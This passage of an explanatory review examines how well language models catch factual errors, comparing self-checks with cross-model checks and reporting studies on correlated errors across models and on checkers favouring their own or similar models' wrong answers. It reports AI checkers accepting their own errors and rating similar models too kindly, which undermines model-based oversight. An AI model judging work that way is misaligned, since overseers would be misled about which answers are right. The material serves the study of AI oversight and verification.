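SAC3 calls the second model every time, which can require a lot of computation. Checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the computation of comparing the small model's own answers. Xue and colleagues looked for a way to get most of the benefit with fewer calls.

The researchers first estimated how well errors could be detected from the generator's answers alone. For each question they drew ten answers, scored how strongly each implied the others, and trained a neural network to predict errors from those scores. Because the network learned from the correct labels, its performance approximates the best that any method of comparing those answers could achieve. The best existing methods already came close, so better ways of repeating the same question and comparing the answers would gain little. Adding ten answers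 from a second model raised this estimated limit, even when the second model was weaker than the generator.

Their method first checks how well the generator's own answers agree with each other. It accepts the claim if they agree closely and rejects it if they disagree strongly. It draws ten answers from the second model only when the agreement falls in between, and then decides by how well those answers match the generator's.

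The method modestly reduced the number of calls to the checker. With Llama-3-70B as the checker, the method's largest gain in AUROC over a self-check was about 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Keeping 95% of that gain still required calling the checker on 72% to 86.5% of questions, while keeping 70% of it required calls on 39.5% to 48.5%. A weaker checker helped most when the method called it on only some of the questions. Calling it more often than that lowered performance, presumably because the checker's mistakes began to count against right answers.

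The two-stage rule can miss the errors that motivated using a second model. A perfectly self-consistent error looks like a safe answer in the first stage, so it never reaches the second model. In the song example, the disagreement among Llama's own answers was only 0.183 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the disagreement between Llama's answers and Mixtral's was 0.922. Mixtral could correct the mistake only if the cut-off for "close agreement" was below 0.183.

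Hamidieh and colleagues criticise the rule for this reason. They used five open models of similar size from different developers and measured how much more a generator's answers differed from the other models' answers than from each other. They then sorted the answers by the generator's consistency. In the most consistent third, the other models disagreed clearly more with wrong answers than with right ones. This also held for the most consistent 5% of answers, which the two-stage rule would normally accept. The difference shrank as the generator became less consistent.

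Both results can be true. Xue and colleagues measured performance over all the questions, and most answers that a model gives consistently may well be right, so finding each error among them would take many checks. But someone who mainly fears confident errors, such as a hospital using a model to look up drug doses, has good reason to run those checks, because skipping the second model when the first is sure would leave those errors undetected.

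Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models, since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding the disagreement between models to the variation in the generator's own answers raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to guessing, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How improbable the answer is to another model

A cheaper cross-check skips the second model's answer altogether. This is the method of Gorbett and Jana, which measures how improbable the first model's answer is to the second. Their score, cross-model perplexity, combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) into one number. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is:

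perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model gives the answer's tokens. If "1942" is a single token and the second model gives it a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 2. A high number means the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer, which the method treats as a warning. The method needs no labelled examples, and the second model has to process the text only once.

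Gorbett and Jana compared this score with several others on MMLU, a multiple-choice test similar to MMLU-Pro, and on trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory. The table gives averages over pairs in which the checker's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points.

| What the check measures | AUROC, MMLU | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's uncertainty about its own tokens | 0.586 | 0.774 |
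| Variation among ten answers from the generator | 0.611 | 0.804 |
| Checker's verdict when asked if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.526 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 |
| Whether the checker's own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.789 |

On the multiple-choice test, measuring the second model's perplexity worked nearly as well as having it answer the question itself, and both worked far better than the self-checks. Asking the second model for a verdict was little better than guessing, so a poor cross-check result may be due to how someone used the model rather than to its knowledge.

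The trivia results count against the view. On these questions, which test recall most directly, comparing ten of the generator's own answers scored best, and even the generator's uncertainty about its tokens did slightly better than cross-model perplexity. This is probably because the models were small, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. If most of their errors vary from one answer to the next, as *OSCAR* found for LLaDA-8B, asking again catches many of them. A second model could gain the advantage as generators grow and their remaining errors become more consistent, but this experiment can't test that.

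Another weakness of perplexity is that it depends on wording as well as fact. A checker that assigns a high probability to "Franklin D. Roosevelt" may assign a low one to "FDR", even though both are right. The trivia answers were at most eight tokens long, which limited how much their wording could vary. A paragraph would leave far more room for such false alarms.

The method can miss a mistake when both models make it. In one MMLU pairing, average perplexity was nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both models were wrong. The generator's own uncertainty was about the same throughout. On reading questions where Mistral-7B was the generator and Qwen2.5-7B the checker, perplexity did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42, while the generator's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to similar gaps in the two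 models' knowledge or to their nearly equal accuracy.

### Which of the two models is wrong

When two models disagree, the checker may be the one that is wrong. Suppose a generator answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a second model answers 700 correctly, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The second model then contradicts all 200 of the generator's wrong answers, but it also contradicts 240 of the right ones, so more than half of the 440 disagreements are false alarms. If the system replaced every disputed answer with the second model's, it would fix 140 errors and introduce 240.

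Real models tend to do poorly on the same hard questions, which would reduce the false alarms but make it more likely that both models are wrong. Still, the example shows a problem with choosing a checker simply because it "knows different things". Such a checker also lacks some of the generator's knowledge, and it will mark right answers wrong on those subjects.

When only one model gets a question right, the others' wrong answers make its answer look doubtful. Hamidieh and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Across their datasets, disagreement between models was a better guide to errors where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) and a worse guide where each model could answer questions that the others couldn't (−0.72). Part of the pattern has a different cause. Tasks such as summarising allow many good answers, so models can disagree without any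 of them being wrong. The correlations are also rough because there were so few datasets.

The most useful checker seems to be one that shares most of the generator's knowledge but not its mistakes. Such a checker is harder to find than a model from another company. Most of the evidence that they exist comes from small open models giving short answers to questions with one right answer. Long texts are harder to test because people can reasonably disagree about whether two passages conflict. A checker trained on much the same text as the generator may also have learned the same mistakes, and Hamidieh and colleagues note that disagreement among models trained on similar data can understate how doubtful an answer is.

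## The case that different models make the same mistakes

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Sceptics of cross-checks argue that models often share errors, because different companies train them on overlapping text by similar methods. If many web pages say that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, two companies' models may both learn the wrong year, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

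On this view, agreement between models can do harm, because it makes people more confident in a claim that may be false. Two models may agree because they are both right or because they share an error, and, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, agreement alone can't show which. The sceptics claim only that models share enough errors for agreement to prove little. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), for example, estimated in *Wavering Oracles* that seven models were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Shared training text may or may not be the cause, but users who rely on agreement risk accepting a shared error either way.

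### How often two wrong models agree

The 60% figure that Song cites comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They took models' answers from two public leaderboards that rank models by test score, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out right answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

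| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Options per question | Same wrong answer if models chose at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 4 | 33.3% | 60% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict. The strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, made by the company Writer. When both were wrong, they chose the same option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using one to check the other would have been almost the same as having a model check itself.

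The 60% covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so the checker would miss a smaller share of the generator's errors. Suppose the checker correctly answers half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. Comparing the two answers exposes all of those errors and 40% of the rest, so 30% of the generator's errors go undetected. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, about 17% would go undetected.

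Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between their differences from the human ratings was about 0.65. This is weaker evidence, because the ratings are a matter of opinion and because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings creates some correlation, since any quirk in the human rating affects both differences.

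### Why better models look more alike

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate which factors go with a higher rate of identical wrong answers between two models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where many entries are adaptations of other models, a shared base design added 7.6 percentage points to that rate. A shared developer added 6.6 points there but only 2.2 on HELM.

More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated rate at which their wrong answers match rises by about 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and nearly 14 on HELM. Someone who sets up a cross-check with the best model from each of two companies is therefore picking a pair whose wrong answers are especially likely to match.

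Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a different measure of similarity, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. If one model puts 0.7 on 1941 and 0.3 on 1942, and another puts 0.6 and 0.4, two answers drawn from those probabilities match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Averaging over all the questions gives the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models put on the right answer, and every question has n options, it is:

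expected agreement = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

For two models that each put 0.6 on the right answer to four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. If their observed agreement is 0.60, their CAPA is about 0.32. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. Unlike the count by Kim and colleagues, CAPA includes agreement on right answers, so two models that get the same questions right score as similar.

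Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains much of the trend.

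Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues used answers to the MMLU-Pro test from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their study doesn't independently confirm that group's results. Goel and colleagues also used a second test, BIG-Bench Hard, and found the same trend.

Despite this trend, better models can share fewer errors in total. In an invented example, two weak models are each wrong on 40% of questions. Both are wrong on 25%, and 45% of those joint errors are identical, so the two give the same wrong answer on about 11% of all questions. Two strong models are each wrong on 10% of questions and both wrong on 6%, and 70% of those joint errors are identical, so they give the same wrong answer on about 4% of all questions. Comparing answers therefore lets far fewer errors through with the strong pair, but it is a less useful check, because it misses 42% of each strong model's errors and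 only 28% of each weak model's.

### Checkers that favour similar models

Shared mistakes can also affect a checker that judges an existing answer instead of producing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine open models judge about 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The checkers had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge.

All nine checkers gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. Some of this is appropriate, because an accurate checker resembles other accurate models and should give them higher marks. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 across the checkers. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B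 had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because it relied on multiple-choice scores. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did better in free text than those scores suggested, so they may have deserved some of their higher marks. Goel and colleagues also say they have shown only a correlation, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

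Kim and colleagues tested a simpler check, which uses the checker's own answers as the answer key. This check systematically overrated models less accurate than the checker, because it counted a wrong answer as correct when the checker had made the same error. The overrating was larger when both models came from the same company. The check also underrated models more accurate than the checker, because it marked their correct answers wrong when the checker's own answer was wrong.

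### Newer models

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. This test used a stricter chance baseline than the leaderboard study. Models choose some answer letters more often than others, so Ding estimated how often each pair would match by chance given the wrong letters each model tended to choose. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many matches as Ding observed.

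| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 | 0.07 |

The first two pairings matched clearly more often than chance. The third, with the largest Claude model, also matched about twice as often as expected, but it covered only 12 questions, so the result could be luck. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions. The models were usually consistent about their shared wrong answers, so asking any of them again would probably not have revealed the errors.

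These numbers are very small, and the three comparisons aren't independent, because all use the same GPT-4.1 answers. Ding calls the test exploratory, but it does make the leaderboard results harder to dismiss as a feature of old or weak models.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of recent models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without internet access. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This seems to be an average over questions, including some that only a few models missed, so it isn't comparable with the 60% on HELM. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a user wouldn't have known which one.

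Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the trend among the leaderboard models, but part of the similarity arises because the comparison counts shared right answers. With accuracies of 90.5% and 86.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would both be right on 79% of the questions even if their errors were unrelated.

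### When the answer key is wrong

All of these studies rely on an answer key to identify mistakes. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models, all now outdated, and found 160 questions that all of them missed among the roughly 12,000 in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven cases, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right, so the strongest agreement in the data was mostly a sign that the models were right.

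Teachers face the same problem with exams. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) warns that when most students choose the same wrong answer, the cause can be a faulty question as easily as a misconception.

Bradley considers faulty questions rare, and the totals support that. Both models in a typical pair missed about 4,600 of the same questions. Even if all 160 questions that every model missed had bad answer keys, they would make up only 3.5% of those shared errors. The true share could be higher, because a question can have a bad key without every model missing it. But bad keys are unlikely to explain why weak and middling models agree so far above chance.

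Wrong answer keys could explain more of the agreement between the best models than between weaker ones. Suppose that 10 questions in a test of 1,000 have wrong keys, and that every model gives the true answer to those 10 and is marked wrong. Two weak models are both wrong on 400 of the other questions and give the same wrong answer on 160 of them, or 40%. Adding the 10 faulty questions raises the rate to 170 out of 410, or 41%. Two strong models are both wrong on only 40 of the other questions and give the same wrong answer on 16, again 40%. The faulty questions raise their rate to 26 out of 50, or 52%. The strong models appear to err more alike, although their real errors overlap no more than those of the weak ones. This could account for some of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report, since both treat the answer key as correct.

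Careful review of the questions doesn't remove the problem entirely. Legal experts reviewed the Colombian questions, and all 15 models still missed five. Manrique and colleagues attribute one to ambiguous wording, one to a disputed legal doctrine, and one to a document the models hadn't received. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid. None of the five clearly shows that every model had learned the same false fact. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) lists ambiguity and near-identical options among the reasons 60 models all missed the same 15 exam questions.

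*The Shared Word* (2026) gave models Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word, with no options to choose from. The researchers reviewed 532 answers that had been marked wrong and had each come up at least six times, and found that only three should have counted as right. Word puzzles aren't factual claims, and some of the repeats may have come from one model answering several times. Still, repeated answers that are marked wrong are usually real mistakes, at least when the questions are good.

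### When there are few answers to choose from

Two models that both get a four-option question wrong have only three wrong answers to choose from, so they will often match by chance. Kim and colleagues allow for this by comparing the observed rate of identical wrong answers with the rate random choice would give. Most questions in the Hugging Face result have ten options, which makes chance matches less likely. The observed rate is lower there than on HELM, as expected, but it is more than three times the random rate, compared with less than twice on HELM.

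Random choice is too low a baseline if models favour certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options and found that such a preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. But the pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained when that model was excluded. Ding's test, which allowed for letter preferences, still found more matching than chance would predict in two of the three pairings.

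When models get a yes-or-no question wrong, they all give the same wrong answer, so researchers can measure only how often models are wrong together. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of them, or 5.7%. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong on about 49% of the questions to produce that many shared errors, about the same as random guessing.

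Multiple-choice options can also hide shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a pool of recent models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the options. With the options, the all-wrong rate (the share of questions that every model in the group answers wrongly) was close to zero. Without them it was 12.7%, or 10 of the 79 questions. The questions were harder without options, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, but guessing also explains much of the difference in the all-wrong rate. If twenty models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, they would all miss a question only 0.3% of the time.

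Ten questions is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The five language models that graded the free-text answers could share mistakes too. Models can also all be wrong without giving the same wrong answer, so comparing answers might still have flagged some of the ten. Offering only a few answer options therefore makes wrong models look more alike than they are, and makes it look rarer than it is for all of them to be wrong.

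### When a wrong answer tempts everyone

Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. If a question asks when the United States entered the Second World War and offers 1941, 1942, 1815 and 2003, a weak model may guess among the three wrong years, and two such models will match a third of the time. Stronger models rule out 1815 and 2003, so those that err all choose 1942, even if they have no training text in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

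If this were the whole explanation, models and people would choose the same wrong options. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared their answers to reading comprehension questions. The models' most common wrong answer was also people's most common wrong answer on 53.9% of the questions, against 34.9% expected by chance. So the same options mislead both to some extent, but the most common wrong answers differed on nearly half of the questions.

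Bradley found that GPT-4o strongly preferred particular answers even when it saw only the answer options, in random order and without the question. This preference has little to do with competence. On one problem, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer as when it could see the question.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models' errors are more alike than people's. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is limited because the human figures come from earlier research, and because forecasts can have matching errors without anyone making a mistake. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical.

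When two models make the same mistake, it gets past the check just as easily whether both chose a tempting wrong answer or both copied the error from the same website. But the cause affects how far these results apply outside tests. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt people, while a model answering an ordinary question isn't given a list that includes 1942, so the overlap in errors may well be lower there. Tan and colleagues found only a small overlap between Llama's and Qwen's self-consistent errors in free-text answers, which is some evidence for this, though Llama may simply have answered more of the questions correctly.

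## Do models accept their own errors more readily than others' errors?

The benefit of using a different model as the checker also depends on whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Suppose two models each accept 70% of false claims, whichever model made them. If they check each other's claims instead of their own, the false acceptance rate stays at 70%. But if each accepts 70% of its own false claims and only 50% of the other's, checking each other's claims lowers the rate to 50%, even though neither model has become more accurate.

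The own-error effect is a model's tendency to accept its own errors more readily than others' errors. A high false acceptance rate in a self-check doesn't prove that the effect exists, because the checker may accept nearly everything from any source. Without this effect, replacing the checker helps only if the new one is better at spotting errors.

### Six models judge one another's mistakes

Jin and colleagues tested for the effect with the six small open models that had accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers about medical images. They collected the six models' wrong answers on five sets of questions and had every model judge every answer. Each judgement took place in a fresh conversation, with the same prompt and no mention of which model had answered. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers.

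All six models accepted their own errors more readily than the others' errors. Jin and colleagues report the size of the effect as an odds ratio, which ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a checker that accepts half of other models' errors has odds of 1. This checker would accept 70% of its own errors at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53. The same ratio makes less difference to a checker that is already lenient, since one that accepts 80% of other models' errors would accept 90% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32.

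Comparing raw acceptance rates could mislead, because some checkers are more lenient than others and some generators make more convincing errors. The statistical model therefore splits the logarithm of the odds into separate parts:

log-odds of acceptance = checker + generator + question set + own-error effect + question effects

The own-error effect applies only when the checker and generator are the same model. The question effects allow for differences in difficulty between questions, and for a checker being unusually lenient on a particular question regardless of which model answered it.

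In a smaller test, the same models judged 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers in that test.

| Checker | Own wrong answers accepted | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
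| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.2 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.4 | 36 points | 10 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.4 | 6 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.5 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.3 | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.4 | 18 points | 8 points |

The average is about 18 points for wrong answers and 10 for right ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that models' general preference for their own answers can't fully explain the own-error effect. The evidence for this is thin, because excluding Gemma-4 shrinks the gap between the two averages from 7 points to about 3.

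A model that is lenient towards its own answers also rejects fewer of its own true claims, which matters when choosing a checker. Suppose the two averages applied to a generator that makes 200 false claims and 800 true ones. Replacing the generator as checker with another model of similar quality would catch about 35 more false claims but reject about 84 more true ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if letting a false claim through did much more harm than rejecting a true one.

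### Testing the answer without seeing it

Self-checking methods can try to avoid this problem by hiding the earlier answer during the check, as chain-of-verification does. On medical images, though, the models still repeated 79.0% of their errors when they couldn't see their earlier answers. Jin and colleagues graded 1,503 of these second attempts afresh and found that only 8.3% were right.

They therefore designed a more elaborate self-check, MirageCheck, which rechecks only the answers that an ordinary self-check has accepted. Suppose a model says that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung. The recheck has four steps, all using the same model:

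1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Say it now answers "the right lung".
2. Without the image, it turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, such as which side the fluid is on.
3. In a fresh conversation, it sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what the image shows.
4. It then reads that record alongside the two answers, in random order, and picks the one the record supports. The original answer stands only if the model picks it.

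Averaged over the models and question sets, false acceptance fell from 71.0% to 44.8%. It was 59.4% with the best competing self-check, which has the model describe the relevant evidence before it sees the answer. The 14.6-point reduction that Jin and colleagues report is the difference between these two methods, although the difference is 19.4 points in other averages in the paper.

MirageCheck does more than apply a stricter cut-off. On one question set, it made the check more accurate overall, while rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random made it less accurate. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, and in a smaller test it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote of nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76%.

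The false rejection rate, calculated from the reported figures, nearly doubled from about 19% to 36%. Jin and colleagues didn't compare MirageCheck with using another model. If the averages from their smaller test carry over, using another model would cut false acceptance by about 18 points and add about 10 points of false rejection, with one call per answer. MirageCheck cut false acceptance by 26 points and added 17 points of false rejection. Self-checking with MirageCheck may therefore catch more errors than using another model would, but it isn't clearly the better choice because it may also add more false rejections.

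MirageCheck also relies on having an image to look at again. A model that recalls the wrong year for a war has no comparable evidence unless it can look the year up.

### Self-checks and cross-checks among 37 models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks and cross-checks across nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to social science. They tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and measured how much a check helps with what they call verifier gain:

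verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the invented example from the start, 80% of the generator's claims were true. Of the claims that passed the self-check, 86.4% were true, a gain of 6.4 points, compared with 91.1% of those that passed the cross-check, a gain of 11.1 points.

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict how well a system would do if it kept asking the generator until the checker accepted an answer. In tests with up to ten attempts, generator-checker pairs with higher verifier gain improved more. But retrying can't fix a self-consistent error. If the generator always wrongly answers 1942, the system either accepts 1942 or never accepts an answer. For such errors, verifier gain better describes a system that withholds rejected answers than one that retries.

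Self-checks produced the smallest gains, checks by another model in the same family produced slightly larger ones, and checks by a model from another family produced the largest. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Favouritism may be only part of the reason. An accurate model avoids easy mistakes, so the errors it does make are hard to spot, while many of the other models' errors are easier to spot. Jin and colleagues allowed for this with the generator term, but Lu and colleagues compare averages that don't fully correct for it.

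Some models also check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a further self-check, probably because they had already failed to catch the remaining errors once. This is a reason to use a different model as the checker even if models don't favour their own answers.

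Lu and colleagues also measured how closely each pair of models' solutions matched, by converting the solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. Similar models may share both a style and mistakes, and either could explain this result.

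Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and that here included practice on reasoning problems. Afterwards, the models solved more problems and were better at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checks. A later version of the paper, *Beyond Solving*, attributes the change to post-training in general. This is the safer reading, because comparing models before and after the whole stage can't isolate the effect of the reasoning practice.

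The type of task mattered too. Checks helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and less with questions that depend on knowledge of science, social science or everyday life. A filled-in Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to solve, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. Checking who sang a song takes much the same knowledge as naming the singer. The advantage of cross-checks in the overall averages is therefore a poor guide to how much they help with recalled facts.

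### Planted wrong answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B and then asked it whether its answers were correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

GPT-4o also wrote three wrong answers for each of 1,929 of the questions: one plausible, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma judged these and its own answers under the same label, "the candidate's answer".

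| Wrong answer that Gemma judged | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| Planted, plausible | 31% |
| Planted, clearly wrong | 11% |
| Planted, unrelated | 2% |

Gemma accepted its own errors almost twice as often as the plausible planted ones, but this doesn't show that it accepted them more readily because they were its own. Its own errors came only from questions it had got wrong, while the planted errors covered all the questions, about three quarters of which Gemma could answer correctly. A wrong answer is easier to reject when you know the right one, just as knowing that Paris is the capital of France makes it easy to reject Lyon.

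On a rough calculation, missing knowledge could account for the entire difference. Suppose Gemma accepts 59% of plausible wrong answers to the quarter of questions it can't answer, whoever wrote them. It would then need to accept only about 22% of wrong answers to the other questions to reach 31% overall. A fairer test would compare Gemma's own errors with planted answers to the same questions.

In the usual test of favouritism, a checker chooses between its own wrong answer and another model's better one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with a third model's wrong answer in place of the checker's own. About 90% of the apparent favouritism remained, so most of it was an ordinary failure to tell good answers from bad ones on hard questions.

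The rest varied widely between models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions about 43%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 65% and 42%. Llama-3.2-3B favoured other models' wrong answers, giving them 31% and its own 19%. The larger models' results come from only 50 to 60 questions each, but larger models tended to show more favouritism on other tasks too.

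The small models that Jin and colleagues tested all favoured their own errors, so model size can't fully explain the results. A difference between the tests might also matter. A checker that sees two answers can reject its own by preferring the other, while a checker that sees only one has to decide that the answer is false to reject it.

### Style, familiar text or a missing fact

Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two explanations. Panickssery and colleagues found that models that are better at recognising their own text favour it more. Wataoka and colleagues found that models favour text with low perplexity, which is text they would be likely to write, though others can write it too. A third possibility is that the checker lacks the same fact as the generator and so finds the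 same wrong answer convincing.

The remedy depends on why a model accepts its own errors. If the checker accepts a claim because it recognises its own style, someone could reword the claim and keep the same checker. Rewording wouldn't help if the checker treats the claim as true regardless of style.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether rewording a model's answers would weaken its preference for them. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs of answers. Replacing just two words of a model's own answer with synonyms made the model less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect when a model judged two other models' answers, which suggests that the edits hadn't simply made the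 answers worse.

They then had each checker paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the checker's style. They expected favouritism to fall further, but it rose. With the difference in style gone, the checkers seemed to choose the answer they agreed with.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether style can outweigh belief by pairing each checker's chosen option with the competitor's explanation, and the competitor's option with the checker's explanation. The three larger models were more likely to pick the competitor's correct option when it came with their own explanation. The two smaller models were more likely to keep their own wrong option when it came with the competitor's explanation. Style, or at least the explanation, can therefore sometimes outweigh the answer.

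Roytburg and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to cases where the checker and another model had each reached the same wrong answer by their own reasoning. Across mathematics, coding and MMLU, three of the 11 checkers, all large models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, still favoured their own response by 8 to 13 points. The other eight showed no such preference on average. A missing fact can't explain the three models' preference, because both responses gave the same answer.

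Familiarity is a weaker explanation for short facts. If Gemma accepted its errors because the text was familiar, it should have accepted the answers it had given a high probability when writing them. But Kumaran and colleagues found that, for Gemma's wrong trivia answers, an answer's probability predicted the verdict no better than guessing (AUROC about 0.5). Gemma's stated confidence predicted the verdict better (AUROC 0.70 to 0.74). The test may understate the role of familiarity, because Gemma always gave its most likely answer and the probabilities may not have varied much.

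Style can hardly matter for the shortest claims. If two models both answer "1942" and the prompt doesn't name the author, the checker receives the same text in both cases. A checker can favour its own errors here only because they tend to be different answers from other models' errors, and ones it rates as more plausible. Jin and colleagues asked for concise answers, so much of the effect they measured may come from this difference in answers, although they say their results don't identify the cause.

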